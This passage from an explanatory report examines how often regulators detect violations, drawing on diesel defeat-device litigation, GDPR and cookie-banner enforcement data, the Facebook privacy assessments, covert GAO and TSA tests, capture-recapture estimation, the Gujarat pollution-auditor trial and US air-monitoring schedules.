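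The court chose the 20 cars to cover a range of technologies rather than at random, so neither 15% nor 60% estimates prevalence among all diesels. But both figures came from the same cars and the same evidence, so the fourfold difference is due only to the change in definition. A detection rate for defeat devices would be just as sensitive to the definition.

The trial also showed that a violation can be hard to prove even with full access. Experts restored the cars' original software, tested them in the laboratory and on the road, and wrote more than 10,000 pages of reports. The judge still found that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. Several allegations would have failed under the wider definition because the owners did not prove that the device made the controls less effective.

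The dispute continues. In October 2026 the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports. Leigh Day had announced in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would seek to appeal. Constable allowed a trial on damages to go ahead against Mercedes and put the others on hold. Mercedes argues that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

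### What road tests and new checks have found since

Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. It extended the requirement to all new cars two years later. In the road test, the car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. The rules set general conditions but not the speed at each second, so there is no fixed speed pattern for software to match. A timer like Fiat's would also run out long before the test ended.

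Roadside measurements show that diesels approved under the new rules emit much less NOx than earlier Euro 6 cars. This is good evidence that the cars became cleaner, but weaker evidence that defeat devices disappeared, because the road test still covers only a limited range of temperatures and altitudes, and a manufacturer could reduce emission controls outside that range. The portable equipment is also less precise than laboratory equipment, so the rules allow somewhat higher emissions on the road.

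Since 2020, EU countries have also had to check vehicles already on the market. Each must carry out at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, and at least a fifth of the checks must concern emissions. A country with 2.8 million new registrations would need 70 checks, including 14 on emissions. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so testing one car can expose a violation in hundreds of thousands. Coverage is therefore better measured by the share of models and software versions tested than by the share of cars, but 14 checks a year would leave most models and versions untested.

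In the United States, the EPA announced in September 2015 that it would add tests that manufacturers could not predict. With these tests it soon found high NOx emissions from about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler pick-up trucks and Jeeps, and in January 2017 it accused the company of hiding software that altered the emission controls. Fiat Chrysler settled the civil case in 2019. Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion over some 250,000 diesel cars and vans. In a settlement made public in December 2023, the engine maker Cummins agreed to a $1.675 billion penalty over allegations that included defeat devices in about 630,000 pick-up trucks from model years 2013 to 2019. None of the three companies admitted wrongdoing in these settlements. If the allegations against Cummins are correct, new trucks with defeat devices were still being sold more than three years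 after Volkswagen was caught.

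## How well do regulators detect false claims about the use of personal data?

Nobody has a credible estimate of the share of false claims about personal data use that regulators detect. Researchers have measured how common some privacy violations are on public websites, where anyone can look for them. But companies use most personal data on their own computers, and outsiders cannot measure that use the way engineers measured diesel exhaust.

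Most of the figures come from Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The GDPR requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to tell people how they use it. A data protection authority in each country enforces the regulation.

### How the authorities learn of violations

People complain, companies report their own data breaches, and the authorities open some investigations themselves.

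People complain about things they notice, such as unwanted marketing calls or a camera pointed at their desk. They rarely know whether a company has kept data it promised to delete or passed their data to another firm.

Companies must notify the data protection authority when personal data is lost or reaches the wrong people. Across Europe, they sent an average of 443 of these breach notices a day in 2025, 22% more than in 2024, according to the Polish news report *Kary RODO w Europie przekroczyły 7,1 mld euro* (Gontarek, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that notices there fell by 16%, and that almost half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Those are honest errors, whereas a company that misuses data on purpose has no reason to report it.

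Inspections can reach further, but regulators carry out few of them. The French authority, the CNIL, made 323 in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Of these, 165 were on the organisation's premises, 126 were online, and the rest were through questionnaires and hearings. About 30% concerned topics the CNIL had chosen in advance, and the others followed complaints, tip-offs or news. One of those topics was data collection by mobile apps, for which it checked ten apps or suppliers of app code.

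More than 109,000 organisations in France have appointed a data protection officer. If every CNIL inspection in the year had been at a different one of these organisations, the regulator would have inspected 0.3% of them, but the share of violators inspected could be higher or lower.

These are the newest official counts for the EU as a whole, from the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), and for two national authorities:

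| Where and when | Complaints or cases from the public | Investigations | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 to late 2023 | Over 100,000 a year | Over 20,000 opened on the authorities' own initiative | Over 6,680 (€4.2 billion) |
| France, 2025 | 20,150 | 323 inspections, whatever prompted them | 78 (€487 million) |
| Ireland, 2025 | 16,160 | 4 large inquiries completed | €531 million |

The national authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The country figures in its report *Clarity in action* (2026) add up to 2,161 fines in 2025. Their total value is €1.146 billion in the report's text and €1.161 billion in its table. Ireland and France imposed about 4% of the fines, which made up almost nine-tenths of the total value. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, averaging about €865 each.

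### Why fines per complaint is not a detection rate

The Austrian campaign group noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day* that on average only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities end in a fine. Decision Marketing's *Revealed* reports that the cases are complaints and own-initiative investigations from 2018 to 2023, and that the national figures range from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. The 1.3% covers only cases the authorities already know about, so it doesn't measure the chance of getting caught.

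Suppose 1,000 companies misuse personal data. Customers notice 100 of them and complain, and another 100 people complain about companies that did nothing wrong. The authority settles or corrects 95 of the real cases and fines the other five companies. Five fines from 200 complaints is a rate of 2.5%, but the detection rate is 10%, because customers noticed 100 of the 1,000 violators. If 10,000 companies were misusing data and customers still noticed only 100, fines per complaint would stay at 2.5% while the detection rate dropped to 1%.

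Many violations end without a fine. The Commission counted over 20,000 complaints that authorities resolved by amicable settlement. In 2025, the CNIL issued 143 formal orders to comply and 83 sanctions.

The number of complaints also changes for reasons unrelated to violations. Irish cases rose by 45% in 2025, and the Data Protection Commission said that many involved people using AI to make their complaints. Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, rose from 555 to 2,725 in a year, and most were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. If AI doubles the number of complaints while the authorities find as many violations and issue as many fines as before, fines per complaint will halve.

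### Counting what anyone can see

Cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to a website to accept tracking, give a much better count of violations. A banner for tracking cookies must make refusing as easy as accepting. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries and used an automated tool to read the banners. (Toubiana works at the CNIL.)

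The tool found a banner on 2,479 of the sites continuously from September 2018 to September 2024. At the start, 73 of these sites (2.9%) let visitors either accept or reject. By the end, 760 (30.7%) did, while 69% still did not. These figures exclude sites with no banner.

The tool also makes mistakes. In tests, it found 65% of the banners that lacked a reject button, and 8.5% of its detections were wrong. Replaying old pages missed more, capturing only 53% of the banners that people found by hand in a sample of 500 sites. Dimova and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound and trust the trend more.

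To compare this with enforcement, the researchers searched GDPRhub, a wiki that summarises over 2,000 national decisions, and found 287 cases about cookies. Their sample contained 1,719 sites without both options, six times the number of cases from all countries and years. The sample is also a small part of the European web, so formal cases must involve only a small share of the sites with this violation.

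Lack of staff is a more likely explanation than failure to detect the rest. An official with a browser can see a missing button in seconds, and the vast majority of authorities told the EDPB (2023) that they did not have enough resources. The 287 cases are also not a complete list, and some concern other cookie violations.

A single case can also change many sites. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL penalised Google and Meta because their banners made refusing harder than accepting. Dimova and colleagues found 16% more French sites complying by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Separately, noyb targeted 500 sites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and 42% had fixed the problem within about three months. Most of those repairs would not appear in a count of fines.

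The differences between countries show how loosely enforcement and compliance go together:

| Country | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Cookie fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None listed |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37 million |
| Slovakia | 43% | None listed | None listed |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million |
| Poland | 20% | 2 | €40,000 |
| Lithuania | 14% | None listed | None listed |

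Across 23 countries, compliance correlated with the number of cases (0.42) and with whether the authority had published guidance (0.62). Enforcement probably helps, but countries that care more about privacy may have both more active authorities and more careful companies. Slovakia had no recorded cases but complied as well as Spain, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere.

A second study, *Breaking the illusion* (2025), examined consent in web forms, such as those for opening an account or joining a mailing list. It used a program called Cosmic on 5,823 popular websites and found 3,599 forms that relied on consent. Only 5.9% of the instances it examined complied fully. The most common failure by far, on 90.6% of websites, was the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The 5.9% figure therefore depends heavily on how strictly the program applied this rule, and a regulator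 might accept some of the sites it flagged.

### Where the view from outside ends

A site makes a false claim when it offers visitors a way to refuse or withdraw consent and then ignores their choice. Failing to provide the button breaks the law but is not a false claim. Researchers can partly test whether a site follows visitors' choices, because their own browser records which cookies the site stores and what the page sends to other companies.

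*Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) tested whether websites let visitors withdraw their consent to tracking and then acted on the withdrawal. Among the 200 most popular websites, it judged 36 compliant, or 22.7% of those it could assess. It then examined 251 sites that used a ready-made consent system and let visitors withdraw. On 52.6% of them, it found no problem beyond the design of the page. The rest either still had a record of consent after the visitor withdrew it, or had told advertising companies about the acceptance but not the withdrawal. Visitors could have noticed this only by inspecting the network traffic.

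Even a perfect record of the traffic shows only what leaves the browser. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on tracking, explains that when a visitor opts out, many sites still contact advertising companies and attach a flag that records the refusal. The companies therefore receive the data anyway, and the visitor depends on them to discard it. A researcher can see the flag, but only a company's own systems record whether the company obeys it.

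Inspecting the data an app sends also can't show what the company does with it afterward. An app store's privacy label lists the data an app collects, and a researcher can compare that list with what the phone sends. If the app sends a user's location when its label says it doesn't collect location, the label is false. But if the label says the company uses location only to show the weather, the traffic looks the same whether or not the company also sells that data.

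TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China were a violation of this internal kind. The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry on its own initiative and fined the company €530 million in April 2025. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the regulator that it did not store this data on servers in China, but that same month it disclosed that it had found some there. The regulator had legal powers and was investigating this very subject, yet it learned from TikTok itself that the statement was false.

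A random audit of companies' internal systems would help estimate how many violations like this go undetected, as it did for tax, but none of the European inspections described here was designed that way. In 2025, 32 authorities jointly checked how organisations delete data on request, and 764 organisations responded, but the CNIL chose the nine it checked from organisations that had already drawn complaints, so its results cannot be projected to others. Studies of cookie banners cannot supply a detection rate either, because they measure how common violations are, and those violations do not have to be hidden.

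### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The order, which became final in 2012, required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, a choice the FTC had to approve. The Daily Herald reported that FTC leaders and veterans acknowledged potential conflicts of interest in the arrangement.

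The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. PwC, the assessor, started from a written assertion by Facebook's management that its privacy programme met these requirements, then examined whether the programme's controls were operating. The order did not require PwC to trace where users' data had gone.

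An academic researcher built a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data on the people who took it and on their friends. In 2014 and 2015 he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Its rules did not allow developers to pass on data in this way, but such a rule gives little protection if nobody checks what happens to the data afterwards. An assessor could confirm that every developer had accepted the rules without finding out that one had broken them.

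Facebook found out about the transfer of user data to Cambridge Analytica in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK*. PwC's third assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, so Facebook knew for more than half of that period. PwC still concluded that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout. When the assessment became public, it was not known whether anyone had told PwC about the transfer. If Facebook kept it from PwC, the assessment failed because it relied on the company for information. If PwC knew, it must have decided that the transfer did not undermine the controls, which would be a failure of judgement or of the standard it had to apply.

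The facts came out through the press. A newspaper reported on the data collection in December 2015, and in March 2018 a former Cambridge Analytica employee described its scale to journalists in Britain and the United States. The assessments had attracted little attention until then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested them under freedom of information law that month and obtained a redacted copy of the latest one (EPIC, 2018).

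PwC cleared Facebook three times, but its first report, in 2013, included a caveat about makers of phones and other devices, who had special access to users' data, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Some could retrieve information about users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Facebook maintained that this did not violate the FTC's order because device makers fell under its exception for "service providers". The FTC therefore had a written warning about one weakness five years before the scandal, in a report that was favourable overall.

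PwC changed its verdict on Facebook's privacy controls after the FTC began investigating. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that in June 2019 PwC sent Facebook an assessment that it said it could not complete, but that would have concluded the controls were not operating effectively. The controls may have become worse since 2017, but it seems at least as likely that PwC applied a stricter standard now that everyone knew what had gone wrong, much as new auditors did with Arthur Andersen's former clients.

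In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the earlier order, including through the leak to Cambridge Analytica. The settlement required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally every quarter. An independent assessment of the reformed programme later found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Outside assessors can evidently find problems in a company's privacy controls, but in this case they reported the serious ones only after a whistleblower had told the regulator where to look.

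## What do planted violations and repeat inspections reveal?

Planted violations give the most direct measure of an inspection's find rate, because the testers know how many there are. If testers carry 27 forbidden items into buildings and guards find 14, the find rate is 52%. Where planting is impractical, two independent inspections of the same place can give a rough estimate of how many violations both missed.

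In published US tests of this kind, detection rates for planted items or false applications ranged from zero to two-thirds. These test cases may be easier or harder to find than real violations.

### Weapons carried past guards

The best-known result comes from airports. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, a find rate of 4%. In one test, the tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

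The figure came from officials briefed on a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, and the government has classified the results. Roth (2015), the inspector general, testified in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. Some details in the press differ from his account. Fortune (2015) put the tests at dozens of airports, and ABC News described the testers as "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system, whereas Roth said they were auditors without special training. If he is right, a practised smuggler would probably get through more often than the testers did.

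The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Its public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), mentions vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gives no numbers. Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) cites an unnamed source who said screening had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." That would be a find rate of about 20%, but the remark is too vague to show that screening had improved since 2015.

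For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators tried to enter 14 federal buildings with a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests (52%). Because there were so few tests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 32% to 71%. The interval also doesn't account for any bias from the choice of buildings, which GAO selected to cover different sizes and regions, not at random.

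The agency that oversees the guards had also run its own tests. GAO found that guards missed the prohibited item in about half of the 488 usable tests from 2020 to 2023. GAO discarded another 41 records, some because the description did not support the stated result or did not describe a test with a prohibited item.

Over the same four years, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors. A find rate of one half suggests that roughly another 750,000 got through. This estimate is crude because many visitors presumably forget they are carrying pepper spray and don't hide it, so guards may find those items more often than a tester's baton.

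The newest results are from hospitals and clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2025, investigators carried a knife in a backpack into 30 of them, and staff never found it, according to GAO (2026). But 28 of the 30 had no metal detector, so the result mainly reflects a lack of screening. At one of the other two, the detector was not in use. At the other, the detector sounded an alarm, but nobody questioned the investigator.

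Investigators also sat in waiting rooms for five minutes, drinking from a bottle labelled vodka. Staff confronted them in one of 26 tests, although security personnel were nearby in eight of the others. GAO could not tell whether they had failed to notice or had noticed and done nothing. Similarly, when a real inspector's report lists no violations, the inspector may have missed some or noticed them and not reported them.

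### False applications sent to regulators

Some tests plant a false statement instead of an object, which is closer to what a regulator faces when a company misreports something.

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three sham companies and applied for licences to possess radioactive material. They rented an empty space for each and did not try to make it look like a working business. Officials visited all three. Their questions led them to refuse two of the licences, but the third company got its licence after an official accepted its assurances. White (2016), writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that GAO then altered the licence and placed orders with two suppliers, which could have given it twice the permitted amount.

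The visits worked in two cases out of three, but an empty room is easy to recognise as fake. A fraudster who paid for furniture and a few staff might have got all three licences. The commission already told officials to visit all unknown applicants, and in 2019 it added questions about security to its guidance for these visits. Better visits don't stop people from buying material with fraudulent licences. In GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used such licences to buy radioactive material through shell companies. As of March 2026, the commission had not adopted GAO's recommendation that sellers confirm such licences with a regulator.

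Regulators who relied on paperwork did worse. In a test published in 2010, GAO invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient goods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label*, the programme approved 15, rejected two and never answered about the other three. One approved product was a "room air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and strips of fly paper attached. The programme failed mainly because nobody verified the energy savings that manufacturers reported.

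Officials replied that they also test products already on sale. GAO's *Energy Star Program* did not evaluate those tests, so its result measures detection only at the application stage. Some of the 15 products might have failed the later tests, although earlier official reviews had found that the programme's controls did not ensure that products met its guidelines.

GAO recently ran a similar test on subsidised health insurance, submitting 20 fictitious applications for 2025. The federal marketplace initially approved 19. The Washington Times reports that it later cancelled one of them because the requested documents never arrived. The other 18 still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). In a smaller test for 2024, officials accepted one applicant's income based on supporting documents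 that GAO had never sent.

The marketplace stopped 10% of these applications. Planted violations measure how often a regulator catches violations, but not how common violations are, so this result can't be used to estimate what share of real applications are false. GAO said it could not estimate from the test how much of the nearly $124 billion spent on the subsidy in 2024 went to fraud.

| Test | Planted | Found or stopped | Find rate | 95% confidence interval |
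|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 (press figure) | 70 | 3 | 4% | 1% to 12% |
| Federal buildings, published 2025 | 27 | 14 | 52% | 32% to 71% |
| Knife at veterans' facilities, 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% |
| Radioactive material licences, 2016 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Energy Star products that got an answer, 2010 | 17 | 2 | 12% | 1% to 36% |
| Health insurance applications for 2025 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

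The three tests of applications count every fake application that officials stopped, whether or not they realised it was fake. The marketplace cancelled one application over missing documents, so it may have recognised fewer than 10% as fake.

### How the testers affect the result

Testers can get almost any find rate by changing how well they hide the item. TSA used to run about 6,500 covert tests a year at a basic, intermediate or advanced level, mostly intermediate, according to GAO's 2016 review, *Aviation Security*. TSA also projects fictional guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Officials may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and they review images that screeners often miss in case those are unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for training, but the average score then partly depends on which images officials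 keep.

Accounting researchers deal with this by giving many auditors the same set of accounts with the same planted error, so that differences in the results come from the auditors. AI researchers have run similar exercises with faults planted in models. An experimenter can also include some accounts without an error to see how often auditors raise false alarms. The covert tests described here did not measure false alarms, so a guard who stopped every visitor would have found every planted knife. But auditors in an experiment usually know they are being tested, and they have no client to question.

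Inspectors who know about a test will also look harder than usual. TSA had two groups run the same test scenarios, one from its headquarters and one made up of staff at the airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the groups' national results using about 15,600 tests from an 18-month period. The results should have been similar if the tests measured only the screeners' skill, but checkpoint screeners consistently caught fewer of the items brought by the headquarters group. The two groups' results for checked baggage were close, perhaps because baggage screeners do not see who hands in the bag.

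GAO saw possible reasons for this when it visited airports. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. According to GAO, an independent contractor had already found that an earlier TSA testing programme probably overstated screeners' performance. Because word spreads quickly, TSA's more careful testers tell the airport's security director only just before they start, test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round.

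Even a perfectly secret test differs from a real fraud. A sham company has no employees to report it and no competitors or customers to become suspicious. Since tips expose many corporate frauds, a test without insiders will understate the chance that someone eventually catches a real one. But a sham company also lacks the tax records, suppliers and past work that a real business can show an inspector. A real company can support one lie with a great deal of genuine paperwork, and an inspector may find that lie much harder to detect than an empty office. I would therefore not treat the find rates in the table as either upper or lower bounds for real fraud.

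### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many violations inspectors miss without planting any. Two inspectors examine the same site without sharing their findings, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many violations each missed.

Suppose inspector A finds 12 violations and inspector B finds 10, of which 6 are the same:

| | B found it | B missed it |
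|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | ? |

A found 6 of B's 10 violations, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the violations at the site, then A's 12 are 60% of the total, and the total is 20. In general:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Here that is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the inspectors found 16 different violations (12 + 10 − 6), so the question mark stands for about 4 that both missed, and their combined find rate is 80%. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 5 violations in common, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

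The formula assumes that a violation A missed is no harder for B to find than one A found. This is usually false, because a well-hidden violation is hard for everyone. Suppose a site has 10 violations in plain view, which each inspector finds 90% of the time, and 30 well-hidden ones, which each finds only 10% of the time. On average the results would be:

| Violations | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
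|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Well hidden | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 12 | 8.4 |

The formula gives 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, but the true total is 40. The two inspectors would have found nearly 16 different violations and would believe they had found about 90% of them, but the real share is 39%. Their lists overlap so much because both consist mostly of the easy cases. If no inspector could ever find the hidden violations, the estimate would be 10, however many of them there were.

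The formula can also overestimate the total. If A is an expert on sales records and B on expenses, their lists will barely overlap even if each finds nearly everything in their own area, and the estimate will be far too high. This makes it hard to interpret the IRS pilot in which regular examiners and specialists reviewed the same wealthy people's returns and generally identified different problems. The small overlap could mean that both groups missed a lot, or only that they were looking for different things. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two inspectors seldom make the same mistake.

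Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed it for estimating how many faults remain in a design after several reviewers have read it. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual number of defects in software documents. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could substantially underestimate the total. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This helps when inspectors occasionally find the harder defects, but no calculation can estimate how many defects there are of a kind that no inspector ever finds.

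### Planting violations where nobody finds any

Testers can combine the two methods by planting violations among real ones. Suppose they insert 10 false entries in a company's records, and an inspector finds 6 of them along with 9 real violations. If the planted entries are as hard to find as the real violations, the inspector found about 60% of each, so there were about 15 real violations and the inspector missed about 6. This is the same calculation as before, with the testers' list of planted entries in place of the first inspector's findings.

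Testers can also plant violations where they suspect inspectors never look. Audits of real taxpayers cannot reveal a blind spot that all examiners share, such as foreign accounts. But if a tax authority filed 50 fictitious returns, each concealing a foreign account, and its examiners found none of the accounts, it could conclude that they probably find no more than 7% of accounts hidden this way. It would still need another source, such as the foreign banks, to learn how many real taxpayers use this method.

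## How do skill, pay, independence and advance notice change what inspectors find?

The best evidence is on pay and independence. In a randomised trial in India, researchers changed how pollution auditors were assigned to clients, paid and supervised, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The evidence on advance notice is nearly as strong, because air near many US monitors is dirtier on days when the monitors are off, and little except the published schedule can explain the difference. The evidence on skill is weaker. Trained and experienced teams report more violations than others, but this is a correlation in ordinary audit records.

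### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, much as Facebook chose its privacy assessor. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

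Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants by lot for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
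- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audit this class of plant, repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

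Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The table gives the share of pollutant readings within the legal limit, worked out from the trial's regression results:

| | Auditors' reports | Surprise repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

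Under the old system, the auditors' figures for particles in chimney smoke were especially implausible. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% of all plants between 75% and 100% of it. Repeat measurements found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The table also gives a rough find rate. Under the old system, 44% of repeat readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15% of readings as over. Assuming they reported no false excesses, they disclosed about 35% of the excessive readings, compared with about 86% under the new system. Pollution changes from day to day, so a repeat reading may not match what the auditor should have found, but random changes would not make the auditors' figures consistently lower.

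Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, which paid more. The researchers could check this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Under the new system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. A lack of skill therefore cannot explain most of what they failed to report under the old one.

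About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

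The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and usually remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

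### Which part of the package worked?

The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant under the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it. If a central fund paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. If the regulator assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, the fee would not cover the samples. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could skip the extra work and keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

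Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. It stayed flat under the old system. Something else could have caused the jump, but only if it affected just one of the two groups. The evidence on repeat measurements is more tentative. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently been checked, perhaps because they realised that those plants might be checked too.

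Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant, including plants' spending on pollution cuts, and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The new system also did little to reduce missing reports, as roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in each year, with no significant difference between the groups.

The results might also weaken over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Evidence from China suggests that a regulated party can find other ways to influence an inspector it did not choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies a reform that assigned outside firms to run cities' air-monitoring stations. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics. Some cities then signed contracts with the firm assigned to them, and air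 pollution dropped around the time of signing. The reform affected such contracts where officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. Banning regulated parties from paying for their inspections may therefore be too narrow if they can still do other business with the inspectors.

Outside pollution control, the evidence on who pays for audits is only correlational. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers to large companies in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better working conditions, so this result alone does not show that payment affects auditors' honesty, but it is consistent with the trial in Gujarat.

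### What happens on days without monitoring

The EPA publishes a calendar each year of the days when many US air monitors will run. A large share of the sites that measure particle pollution do so only every sixth day, because staff have to collect a filter and send it to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran every day.

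*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure particle pollution on the five days in six when ground monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitors are running. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, it detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones between 2001 and 2013, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

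Weather and business do not follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the most plausible cause. Zou tested this in several ways:

- There was no gap around sites that ran every day.
- There was also none around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.
- At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap disappeared afterwards, even though the national calendar continued.

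After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on days when it would have taken readings and barely changed on other days. Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without polluting more on the days in between.

The average of 1.6% hides much larger differences. When a county's particle pollution in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, the gap was over 7%. When pollution had been far below the limit, there was no gap. Suppose a county averages 16 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7% less on monitored ones. The true average over all days is 15.8, but the monitor records 14.9 and the county passes. (This assumes that the percentage from the satellite also applies at ground level.)

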